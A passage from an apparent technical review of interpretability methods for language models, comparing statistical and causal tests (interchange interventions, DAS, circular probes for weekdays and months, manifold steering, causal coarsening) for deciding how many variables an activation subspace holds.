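and the rest of the computation continues as if nothing had happened. The same is true of any change that leaves the output of all later layers the same. Grant and colleagues give the example of a subspace in which later layers use only the sign of each value. Moving a value from 0.8 to 3 may be unnatural, but it has no effect on the answer.

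Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. If the change affects a later layer and a still later one cancels the effect, the final answer is a reliable guide to the network's behaviour, but we can't conclude anything about the affected layer from its activations during the swap.

In harmful cases, the unnatural state activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Suppose that in the disc example, a later unit responds only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. The largest sum on the disc is 1.41, so no natural activation triggers the unit, but the swapped state (1, 1) does because its sum is 2. If the unit pushes the output towards the predicted answer, the swap appears to confirm the causal model. The test won't detect the problem if the unit affects only prompts outside the test set.

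Grant and colleagues address this by adding a term to the training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. In the earlier price-comparison experiment with Alpaca, the loss reduced departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. A modified version that acts only on the subspaces carrying the variables also made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues present the method as a first step. It reduces all departures, so it doesn't identify which ones were harmful.

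Staying close to natural activations also doesn't guarantee that a measured effect comes from the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping an activation's component along one direction never moves the activation further than patching the whole state does, but can still redirect attention in a way that whole-state patching doesn't.

The remedy is better suited to finding a subspace that carries a variable than to testing whether that subspace can be divided. For weekdays, it would favour swapping the whole plane, since that turns one real day into another. But to find out what each coordinate does, the researcher has to swap one without the other, and the resulting points don't correspond to any day, which training can't change. If the network then gives a strange answer, the plane may be a unit, or the unnatural point may have activated something unrelated. The first explanation is more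 convincing if swapping one coordinate also fails when the result is close to natural activations.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

All the swaps so far used a rotation to translate activations into variables. The theory of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear alignment maps, and some variables may need them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect IIA. A perfect IIA is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm unless the map is restricted.

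The main assumptions are that different inputs have different activations at every layer, that the later layers can produce any possible output given the right activation, and that the network already solves the task. The map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the value of whatever variable the algorithm uses, and after the swap selects an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

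In the small network for "and" from the previous section, the activation holds p and q. A different causal model could use p and a variable x that is true if exactly one of p and q is true. This model answers "true" if p is true and x is false, so it gives the same result as the network for every input.

To swap x, we use the map to convert (p, q) to (p, x), replace x with its value from the source, and convert back. Suppose both inputs are true in the base and only q is true in the source. The swap keeps p true and makes x true, which makes q false. The network then outputs "false", as the new model predicts. This works for all 16 pairs of base and source, and every swapped activation is one that a real input produces. No single direction in the plane can do this. A researcher who allows curved maps would therefore find perfect support for both models, and the test couldn't show whether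 the network's second variable is q or x.

The number of variables becomes just as arbitrary. A lookup table can describe each month by its quarter and its place within the quarter. February is the second month of the first quarter and December is in the fourth, so replacing February's quarter with December's gives November. Any network that answers correctly for all twelve months would pass every swap of this kind, and the month circle would count as two variables no matter how the network uses it. The seven weekdays could not be split this way, but only because seven is prime.

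Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps in practice. On the task with the two names, their maps reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights. These models can't do the task at all, so the score must have come from the maps rather than the networks.

The theorem doesn't apply to maps restricted to rotations. A rotation can't rearrange activations freely, so it fails to match some causal models, such as the one with p and x, and both its failures and its successes are informative. But the restriction doesn't fully rule out effects that come from the map. Sutter and colleagues noticed that even a linear map sometimes reaches a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the map may have learned part of the task. CausalGym likewise found that DAS has effects at every stage of training, even in a newly initialised network. Running the same search on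 a network with random weights is a useful check on both kinds of map, although it can't show which sites in the trained network are affected.

Grant and colleagues allow any invertible linear map, which can stretch and slant the axes as well as rotate them. This would solve a problem that rotations have with independent variables whose directions aren't perpendicular, such as two bits stored 60 degrees apart. But it also removes the limit on how large a learned effect can be. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the largest effect a perpendicular split can give is 1.207. With a slanted split, one part can move the activation by (1, 10) and the output by 11, while the other part moves the output by −10. The two effects still add up to 1, so it is even more important to compare the part's effect with the effect of the whole change.

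## What interventions found in subspaces picked out by statistics

Researchers can choose a subspace using only the distribution of activations, without using the model's output. If swapping the subspace's contents then changes the model's answer as expected, the effect can't be the result of training the subspace to produce it.

### Moving a point around the circle

Engels and colleagues started from the weekday circles. They tested models on their 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months (twelve starting months, and one to twelve months ahead). Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. Neither model could solve the same kind of sum written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

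To locate the circle, they took the activations at the token for the starting day and kept the five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, that sends each activation as close as possible to

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α is the number of the day, from 0 to 6. For months, the 7 becomes a 12. The fit uses the names of the days but not the network's answers.

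To change Monday to Thursday, the intervention wrote Thursday's ideal point into the plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. This differs slightly from an interchange intervention because the new value comes from the ideal circle, not from a run on another input. Six alternative days for each weekday question and eleven alternative months for each month question gave 294 and 1,584 interventions, respectively. The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative score means that the network now ranks the new answer higher, and zero means that it ranks them equally.

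In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect declined around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the question.

Changing the circle also usually had more effect than replacing all five principal components, even though the five include the circle's plane and replacing them changes at least as much about the day. But this comparison favours the circle, because the two interventions treated the rest of the activation differently. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest with its average when they changed the circle, but left it unchanged, along with any information it held about the old day, when they replaced the five components.

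They also wrote in points that belong to no day, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. From Mistral's answers when they did this in layer 5, they concluded that the angle encodes the day. This experiment comes closest of all theirs to testing whether the plane can be split. Swapping one coordinate between two days gives a point at most 1.41 times the radius from the centre, so the grid covers every such point. If the angle determines the answer, the effect of either coordinate depends on the other, as one would expect if the plane holds one variable.

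### The plane from the autoencoder

Engels and colleagues used the same questions to find the circular probe's plane and then to test it, so they repeated the experiment with the weekday plane they had found by clustering a sparse autoencoder's directions. They had this plane only for layer 8 of Mistral, but they also tried it on neighbouring layers.

| Source of the plane | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
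|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder cluster from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane is about a fifth less effective than the trained probe. At layer 6, the trained probe has no effect, while the autoencoder's plane works slightly better than it does at layer 8. The trained probe may have relied on details of the 49 prompts at layer 8 that don't carry over. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder found something truer, or at least more robust.

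This is the best evidence from these experiments that a statistical search can find a subspace that a network uses. But people still picked out the weekday cluster by eye and used the day names to fit a circle within the plane.

### What averaging the rest leaves open

Engels and colleagues averaged the rest of the activation because it might contain a second copy of the day that would interfere with the change. Their result shows that the plane is sufficient when that token provides no other information about the day, but not how much the network relies on the plane in a normal run.

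Suppose a network stores the day twice, once on a circle and once along seven separate directions, and later layers add up the evidence from both. If a researcher changes the day on the circle and averages away the seven directions, only the circle determines the answer. If the researcher leaves the seven directions in place, they still encode the original day, so the answer may not change. To test whether the circle is necessary, the researcher would average the plane containing it and keep the rest.

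Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tested both sides of such a division, although for the meaning of whole sentences. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one original. For "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and a sentence with a different meaning is "What is the national currency of France?" They then looked for directions v with a high value of

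vᵀS₁v / vᵀS₂v.

S₁ measures how activations vary when the meaning changes, and S₂ measures how they vary between paraphrases. The best directions form a subspace in which activations change with meaning but hardly with wording. The calculation uses only activations, although the researchers decide which sentences count as paraphrases.

They swapped this subspace at the last token in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token predictions stay the same and grows as the predictions change more. The divergence was 0.034 to 0.052 when the source was a paraphrase, 0.337 to 0.427 when it was a related sentence with a different meaning, and 0.974 to 0.986 when the source came from another group.

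Part of this contrast follows from how Dasgupta and colleagues chose the subspace. Paraphrases have nearly the same values in it, so swapping those values between paraphrases barely changes the activation. They also ran the more informative opposite swap, keeping the chosen subspace and swapping the remaining dimensions. The predictions changed here too, by similar amounts for paraphrases and for sentences with different meanings. They infer that the remaining dimensions probably also contain some of the meaning. A subspace can therefore have the expected effect without containing all of the network's information about the variable, and averaging the remaining dimensions would have hidden this.

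### No effect on one task

GPT-2 Small has clear circles, but it gets only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right. Random guessing would get 7 and 12 right on average, so there is no sign that GPT-2 can use the circles for arithmetic.

But low accuracy doesn't show that an intervention would fail. GPT-2 might, for example, use the weekday circle to continue a list of days even though it can't count three days ahead. It might even use the circle for the arithmetic questions, and an intervention would show this if moving the point changed which wrong answer GPT-2 gives.

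The other known mismatch is closer to a real negative result. Engels and colleagues report that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that GPT-2 represents the numbers from 0 to 100 along a U-shaped curve, but that this representation is not causal. Engels and colleagues add that the curve has been seen with only one kind of prompt. The network could still use it in other tasks.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, give an example of how much the choice of task can matter, although they learned their subspaces by DAS rather than picking them out by statistics. They gave models a sorting rule under which blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour that the model reports and another to change the person it chooses.

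In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, swapping the colour-trained subspace always changed the reported colour and never changed the chosen person. Swapping the other subspace always changed the person and also changed the reported colour 32% of the time. A researcher who had asked only about Anna and Ben would have concluded that the model doesn't use the colour-trained subspace. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, another small model, where swapping the colour-trained subspace also changed the person 49% of the time.

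So a swap without effect shows only that the network doesn't use the subspace on the task tested. Showing that the network never uses it requires much broader evidence. For example, one could replace the activations in the subspace with their average over a large sample of ordinary text and check whether the network's predictions get worse.

### Five circuit tests in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn's search divides a whole layer into subspaces, so they could also check whether a piece of information is concentrated in one of them. They tested this at places in GPT-2 Small where earlier studies had traced particular information. Four of their five tests use the task with two names, such as Mary and John, where the "subject" is the name that occurs twice. The fifth uses sentences in which an event's end year must be later than its start year.

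In each test, they changed one piece of information in the input, swapped the subspaces one at a time and recorded how much each swap affected the output. They summarised these effects with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the total effect.

They compared their method, neighbour distance minimisation, with several alternatives, including clusters of autoencoder directions and a random rotation. All the methods used the same number and sizes of subspaces. Layers in the table are numbered from 0.

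| Information changed | Neighbour distance | Autoencoder clusters | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of the first year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Average of these five | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
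| Average including adjusted scores | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The adjusted scores divide each subspace's effect by its number of dimensions or by the variance of its activations. Huang and Hahn emphasise the overall averages in the last row, where their method has a clear lead. But on unadjusted scores, their method is level with the autoencoder clusters, and it does worse in both tests at layer 8. In the layer 8 test of the subject's position, it also does worse after adjusting for variance (0.38 against 0.54).

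Neighbour distance leads mainly because of the adjustment for size. Its size-adjusted score averages 0.71, compared with 0.42 for the clusters, which suggests that the clusters' largest effects often came from large subspaces. Someone who only wants to change a variable needs most of the effect in one subspace, however large, so the unadjusted score matters more to them. The adjusted score is more relevant to whether the subspace is that variable, because a large subspace has more room for other information.

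Huang and Hahn consider a Gini coefficient above 0.6 satisfactory. If k of n subspaces share the effect equally and the others have none, the coefficient is 1 − k/n. With 11 subspaces, it is 0.91 when one subspace has the whole effect, but still 0.64 when four share it. The 0.89 for the previous token therefore suggests a single main subspace, but the 0.63 for the subject's position at layer 8 could mean several. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose their method's settings.

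None of these tests changes only part of a subspace, so they leave open whether any of the subspaces could be divided further.

### Knowledge from memory and from context

Huang and Hahn's other experiment separates two sources of an answer. The prompt first makes a false claim, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later repeats the sentence without its last word. A model can answer "Literature" by copying from the prompt or "Physics" from what it learned in training. Huang and Hahn used more than 500 such prompts each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B.

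The replacement activations came from two altered versions of each prompt. One version uses an invented name in both sentences, so the model can still copy "Literature" but has no facts about the person to recall. The other uses the invented name only in the first sentence, so the model can still recall facts about Planck, but the prompt no longer contains a claim about him.

Qwen normally gives the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the whole activation in a middle layer with the one from the version without a known person raises this to 100%. Replacing only one subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, has the same effect. Replacing that subspace's contents with those from the version without a claim about Planck leaves the share of answers from memory unchanged. A separate subspace of 64 dimensions affects copying from the prompt but not recall. Some subspaces in Gemma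 are similarly selective, while subspaces from the comparison methods usually affect both recall and copying.

This is the pattern that the causal criterion requires of two separate variables, and a search that didn't use these questions found both subspaces. The evidence only concerns whether the two subspaces are separate from each other. A 256-dimensional subspace for recalled knowledge could still contain many variables, such as the person's field and nationality. Huang and Hahn also urge caution because they don't know the detailed circuits in these models, and they swapped each subspace at every token of the prompt.

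### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations from one value to another in small steps rather than in a single jump, as a swap does. This tests whether the shape of the path between the two values matters.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, mostly at layer 28, and asked it to add to weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activations across all questions with that answer. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They built a second curve the same way from the model's output probabilities. The curves for weekdays and months close into loops, and those for letters and ages have two ends.

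Distances along the activation curve closely match distances along the output curve, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for the other two tasks. Straight-line distances between the same activations match distances along the output curve less well, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages.

To test cause and effect, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. They measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve M by

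E = ∫ d(γ(t), M) dt,

where γ(t) is the output at point t of the path, which runs from 0 to 1, and d is the distance to the nearest point on M. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are identical. Lower values of E mean more natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using optimisation to find activations that would produce it. They measured how well the resulting path followed the activation curve, as an R² with a maximum of 1.

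| Task | E along the curve | E along a straight line | R² of the path recovered from outputs | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, steering in a straight line strays 2.8 times as far as steering along the curve. The most likely answer passes through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes become more likely than any day. This may be because the straight line passes far from every day. On an ideal weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre.

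The results support treating the weekday loop as a unit, because moving activations straight across it gives outputs unlike the model's normal ones. The curve is also a fairer test than the very flexible maps that can make any network match any algorithm. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to activations before they intervened, so it could not have been adjusted to make the interventions produce the right outputs.

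There are two reasons for caution. The reverse search covered only 32 of the 64 components used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a different route elsewhere in the activation. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations may resemble the outputs simply because they are about to become outputs.

The last reason is that each weekday curve passes through seven averages, and the smoothing method determines its shape between them. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states in this same model. A low E between Monday and Tuesday may therefore show that two interpolated curves agree, without showing that the model's activations normally occur at the points in between.

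Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Steering along the network's curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight line produced frames with a blurred car. The match between the two curves is weaker evidence than these frames, because one curve is based on "output" probabilities for the car's position, which are computed from distances between the same activations that define the other curve.

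### Two coordinates that move separately

Weekdays and ages each need one coordinate along a curve, but Wurgaft and colleagues also tried a task that needs two. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk, in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before it. After enough steps, the model predicts the neighbours of the current word, and the average activations for the 25 words form a surface with the layout of the grid.

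Moving the activation along one direction of this surface changed the predicted row while the column stayed nearly the same, and moving it along the other direction did the reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues show this separate control in plots averaged over five prompts. When the activation moved in a straight line through activation space instead, the predictions jumped between the endpoints. They also fitted a surface for a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder. For both grids, distances on the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in the outputs.

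Row and column thus meet the causal criterion for two variables and nearly meet the statistical one. If the walk chooses each neighbour with equal probability, knowing the row provides only about 0.0005 bits about the column. But the surface is bent into a dome, because the walk visits the middle of the grid more often than the edges, and no rotation can flatten it. The separability index tries only rotations, so it could find some dependence between row and column even though they are almost independent and can be controlled separately using curved coordinates.

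In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a task with numbers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one have roughly the right mean and standard deviation. The activations form one curve as the mean changes and another as the standard deviation changes.

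In one experiment, researchers tried to move the mean of a model's predictions from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they moved the activations along a straight line, the predictions were spread much too widely by the time the mean reached 500, whereas moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A researcher who tested only the straight direction might conclude that the model can't change the mean without changing the spread, and therefore that the two form one variable.

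The model's ordinary behaviour also distinguishes the mean from the spread. When the numbers in the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the predicted spread first grew and took about 300 more tokens to return to its correct value. But Sarfati and colleagues report that the surface for all combinations of mean and spread isn't the sum of the two separate curves, so how far the activation has to move to change the mean depends on the current spread.

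### Comparing the number of dimensions

Another way to compare the two criteria is to count the dimensions each one needs. Steele and colleagues did this in July 2026 for how models track context. Their prompts give an object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other prompts replace the painting with a dream, a belief, the past or another unreal setting. The variable is which setting the model takes the colour from.

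The statistical count of dimensions uses the average difference between activations for reality and for each kind of alternative. These differences span about four to five effective dimensions out of a possible ten in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. One shared dimension accounts for about 40% of the variation.

For the causal count, they used DAS to learn subspaces of increasing size and recorded how often a swap made the model give the painting's colour. The results for Qwen were:

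| Subspace swapped | Swaps that gave the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 58.3% |
| Average difference between painting and reality | 58.3% |
| Learned, 1 dimension | 88.3% |
| Learned, 2 dimensions | 96.7% |
| Learned, 4 dimensions | 100% |

In single runs on Pythia and Falcon, one learned dimension was enough to reach 100%. Steele and colleagues describe the causal rank of one to four as matching the geometric rank of four to five, but the causal rank covers only one kind of setting, while the geometric rank covers all of them together.

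A better comparison comes from their test of whether a subspace learned for one kind of setting also works for the others. Scores run from 0, for a random subspace, to 1, for the subspace's success on its own kind. With four dimensions, the scores were 0.79 for Qwen, 0.82 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon, similar to those with eight. Going down to two dimensions lowered the score by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, but not in Falcon. The causal count is therefore about four in Qwen and Pythia, close to the statistical count, and two or fewer in Falcon.

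The two methods can find the same number of dimensions without finding the same subspace. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two four-dimensional subspaces can easily be perpendicular. The most obvious direction to take from the statistics is the average difference between painting and reality, but swapping along it worked about as well as swapping along a random direction. Over three runs, the average difference scored 59% and the random direction 56%, compared with 96% for a single learned dimension.

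Some of that gap may come from training, since DAS tends to find directions with larger effects than the network's own. The comparison is also between a single statistical direction and a whole subspace optimised for the task. A more direct test would swap the four or five leading statistical dimensions together and compare the result with a learned subspace of the same size. If the statistical dimensions still did no better than random ones, the matching counts would be a coincidence.

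## Cases in which the two criteria give different answers

When a statistical and a causal test give different answers about a language model, one of the criteria may be wrong, or a researcher may have run one of the tests badly. Small constructed networks rule out the second explanation, because we choose the weights and inputs and can calculate the exact result of each test.

### Two bits that feed an exclusive-or

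Suppose a plane holds two independent fair bits, p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The only later component outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

The activations lie at the four corners of a square. The separability index is 0 bits along the axes of p and q, so by the statistical test the subspace contains two variables.

A causal tester who swaps only p also concludes that there are two variables. The swapped state combines the source's p with the base's q. Some input produces this combination naturally, and the output is always the exclusive-or of the two bits. A causal model with separate variables for p and q therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

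By contrast, a tester who checks additivity reports one variable. Suppose both bits are false in the base and true in the source. Swapping either bit alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but swapping both leaves it at 0. The separate effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 0, so the effects are not additive.

The equation in Engels and colleagues' appendix also fails here. Suppose the output is the product of the two coordinates, which is +1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. Running the later component on one part alone sets the other coordinate to 0, so the output is 0 for each part alone but +1 or −1 for the two together.

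The two causal tests give different answers, and only one of them disagrees with the statistics. The half-swaps are the more reliable test here, since additivity fails only because of how the later component combines the bits.

Swapping p raises the output in a quarter of all base–source pairs, lowers it in another quarter and doesn't change it in the rest. The average change is zero, so a tester who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that p has no effect on the output.

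### Two bits that nearly always agree

Suppose one bit records whether a text is in French and the other records whether it is about France. One later component uses the first bit to choose the language of the next word. Another component uses the second bit to choose between euros and dollars when the text mentions a price. Each bit is true on half of the inputs, and the two bits agree on 98% of inputs. The exceptions are texts such as an English guide to Paris or a French newspaper story about Quebec.

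If the bits agree with probability a, their mutual information is 1 − H(a), where

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

is the uncertainty about whether they agree. We can also rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures the sum of the bits and the other their difference. The sum is zero exactly when the bits disagree, and the difference is zero exactly when they agree. Each therefore reveals whether the other is zero and nothing more, so they share H(a) bits. At every other angle the coordinates share 1 + H(a).

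| Inputs on which the bits agree | Information shared by the original bits | Information shared by sum and difference | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.80 |
| 89% | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.89 |
| 98% | 0.86 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.98 |

At 98% agreement, both indices are best for the sum and the difference, because these axes share the least information and 98% of the points lie on the line where the difference is zero. A statistical tester would report one variable for "French in general" and another that is active only on the occasional mismatched text, which is a fair summary of the texts.

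It is a poor summary of the network. Take a French text about France as the base and an English text about America as the source. Swapping the first bit, which encodes language, gives the state of an English text about France, so the next word is in English but the price is still in euros. Swapping the second bit, which encodes the country, keeps the next word in French and changes the price to dollars. But swapping the sum of the bits changes both the language and the currency. The difference is zero in both texts, so swapping it has no effect.

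The difference axis does even worse when the source is the story about Quebec. Swapping only the difference moves the activation's position in the plane from (1, 1) to (2, 0), a state that no text produces, with a double-strength signal for French and no signal either way about France. The sum and the difference each take three values, but only four of their nine combinations occur, whereas all four combinations of the original bits occur.

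A causal tester can still miss this by checking only the language. In 96% of random pairs of texts, the two bits agree within each text. For those pairs, swapping the sum is the same as swapping both bits, so the tester would find that swapping the sum works nearly as well as swapping the correct bit. The tester would have to check the currency as well to see the mistake.

If we keep the weights the same but collect equal numbers of all four kinds of text, the separability index falls to 0 along the original bits, and the statistical test gives the same answer as the causal one. Every swap gives the same result as before, because the result depends only on the weights and the two activations. The statistical answer changes when the two bits agree in 89% of the texts, so adding more Canadian newspapers to the collection can change it.

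The mixture index is also sensitive to noise in this case. Its band narrows as the points get closer to the line, and here it extends only 0.02 to either side. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction would leave about 17% of the points inside it. The best band would then run through one corner of the square and contain about 47% of the points. The separability index is less sensitive, because equal noise in every direction can only reduce the mutual information between the sum and the difference.

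### A circle that nothing reads

A network may represent structure that it doesn't use. Suppose the inputs contain a weekday and a colour, and the network answers only questions about the colour. In one plane, the activations for the seven weekdays form a perfect circle, but the next weight matrix multiplies everything in that plane by zero.

For a circle that the network does not use, the statistical test gives a separability index of 1.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.29, the same values as for a circle that the network uses, and so identifies one irreducible feature. The causal test finds no variable, because swapping the whole plane or either coordinate never changes the network's answer. The plane also passes the additivity test perfectly, but only because every effect is zero, and this could be mistaken for evidence of two variables.

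We know that nothing reads this circle because we set the weights ourselves. We can't say the same of GPT-2's weekday circle.

The same problem arises in causal research outside interpretability. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) simulated 100 neurons during the presentation of images. A horizontal bar makes 50 of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same 50 fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The image doesn't affect the other 50, which fire in a rhythm of their own half the time. Grouping the recordings by appearance would split every real type of response in two, depending on whether this irrelevant rhythm was present. The researchers instead grouped recordings by how probable each was after each image, and recovered the four real types (pulse, rhythm, both and neither) from 10,000 trials.

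### One plane with two readers

The causal test also has a weakness, because different parts of a network can use the same plane differently. In the ideal weekday circle, for example, one component might use the angle to count days forward, while another uses only whether the day falls on a weekend.

The second component needs only one direction, the one that points midway between Saturday and Sunday. Saturday and Sunday have a coordinate of 0.90 along this direction, Monday and Friday 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday −0.62, and Wednesday −1. Any cut-off between 0.22 and 0.90 separates the weekend from the weekdays.

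If Monday is the base and Saturday is the source, swapping only this coordinate makes the weekend component output "weekend", as it should. The counting component receives a point about 22 degrees from Sunday and 30 degrees from Monday. If it uses the nearest day, Sunday, its output for "two days later" is "Tuesday", which is wrong for both Monday and Saturday.

A causal test that uses only weekend prompts would find a one-dimensional variable and a second dimension that has no effect, while one that uses only counting prompts would find that the plane is a unit. In the terms of Engels and colleagues' appendix, the smallest representation space has one dimension for the weekend prompts and two for the counting prompts. Both results are correct for the component tested. The statistical test gives the same two index values whatever the question.

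The exclusive-or network becomes another example if we add one component that outputs p and one that outputs q. The table shows the answers when both bits are false in the base and true in the source.

| Question | Nothing swapped | Only p swapped | Only q swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the bits differ? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is p true? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is q true? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

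The additivity test fails on the first question and passes on the other two. So the number of variables depends on the question, even when the plane, the weights and the kind of test are fixed.

Chalupka accepts this kind of dependence in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017). He rejects the idea that the world has one true set of variables and gives the example of an insect, which may care much more about brightness, edges and motion than about objects and faces.

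A tester can at least combine the questions by treating two values of the plane as different if any component responds to them differently. The weekend question divides the seven days into two groups and the counting question divides them into seven, so combining the questions gives seven groups.

### The causal coarsening theorem

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) formally defines this way of grouping values. In its setup, an image I may cause a behaviour T, such as a neuron firing. A hidden cause H may influence both, which makes it a confounder.

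They define two ways to sort the possible images into groups. In the observational partition, images i and j belong together if they predict the behaviour equally well, that is, if

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).

In the causal partition, they belong together if *creating* either image would have the same effect:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

Here "man" stands for a manipulation that changes the image and leaves everything else alone. The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the hidden cause:

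P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, H) P(H | i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, H) P(H).

Both sums run over the values of H. An image is evidence about H if we only observe it, but not if we made it ourselves.

In one example, a hidden cause is present half the time. When present, it puts a vertical bar in an image and makes a neuron more likely to fire. The image also has a horizontal bar half the time, independently of the hidden cause, and this bar affects the neuron directly.

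| Bars in the image | Chance of firing when observed | Chance of firing when a researcher creates the image |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |

If an observed image has only a horizontal bar, the hidden cause is absent, so the chance of firing is 2/3. If a researcher creates that image, the hidden cause is still present half the time, so the chance is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 5/6. Adding a vertical bar by hand does not change this chance. The four observational groups therefore combine in pairs to form two causal groups.

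The causal coarsening theorem generalises this pattern. In almost all cases, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one: it may merge observational groups but never splits them. In these cases, two images that give the same prediction of the behaviour also have the same effect on it. The reverse need not hold, as in the vertical bar example.

The theorem greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, too many to test. A researcher can instead sort the images by what they predict, run one experiment for each group (which may mean showing one image many times), and then merge the groups that turn out to have the same effect. In the example, that takes four experiments.

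"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. Exceptions do exist, and Chalupka and colleagues give a numerical example in which neither partition is a coarsening of the other.

The theorem's statement has changed since 2014. It originally concerned all probability distributions with a given observational partition. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding an error in an earlier version. Chalupka's thesis instead fixes the causal partition and the grouping of images by how probable each is under every value of the hidden cause. The change matters because most choices of probabilities that give two images equal predictions do so by coincidence, and the images then usually have different effects. The thesis version sets such coincidences aside by assuming that images fall into groups for a reason.

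### From images to activations

Applying the theorem to activations inside a language model is an inference, because these works are not about such activations. On this reading, the chosen subspace corresponds to the image and the network's output to the behaviour. The rest of the activation is the confounder, because it varies with the subspace and also influences the output. A swap counts as a manipulation, since it changes the subspace and keeps everything else at its base value.

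Suppose a two-dimensional activation subspace holds two bits. Later layers read the first bit from this subspace, but they read the second from a copy elsewhere. Both bits help predict the output, so the statistical test finds four groups of activations. Swapping activations in the subspace changes the output only when the first bit differs, so the causal test finds two. A researcher who starts from the four groups doesn't need to compare activations within a group, because they hold the same two bits.

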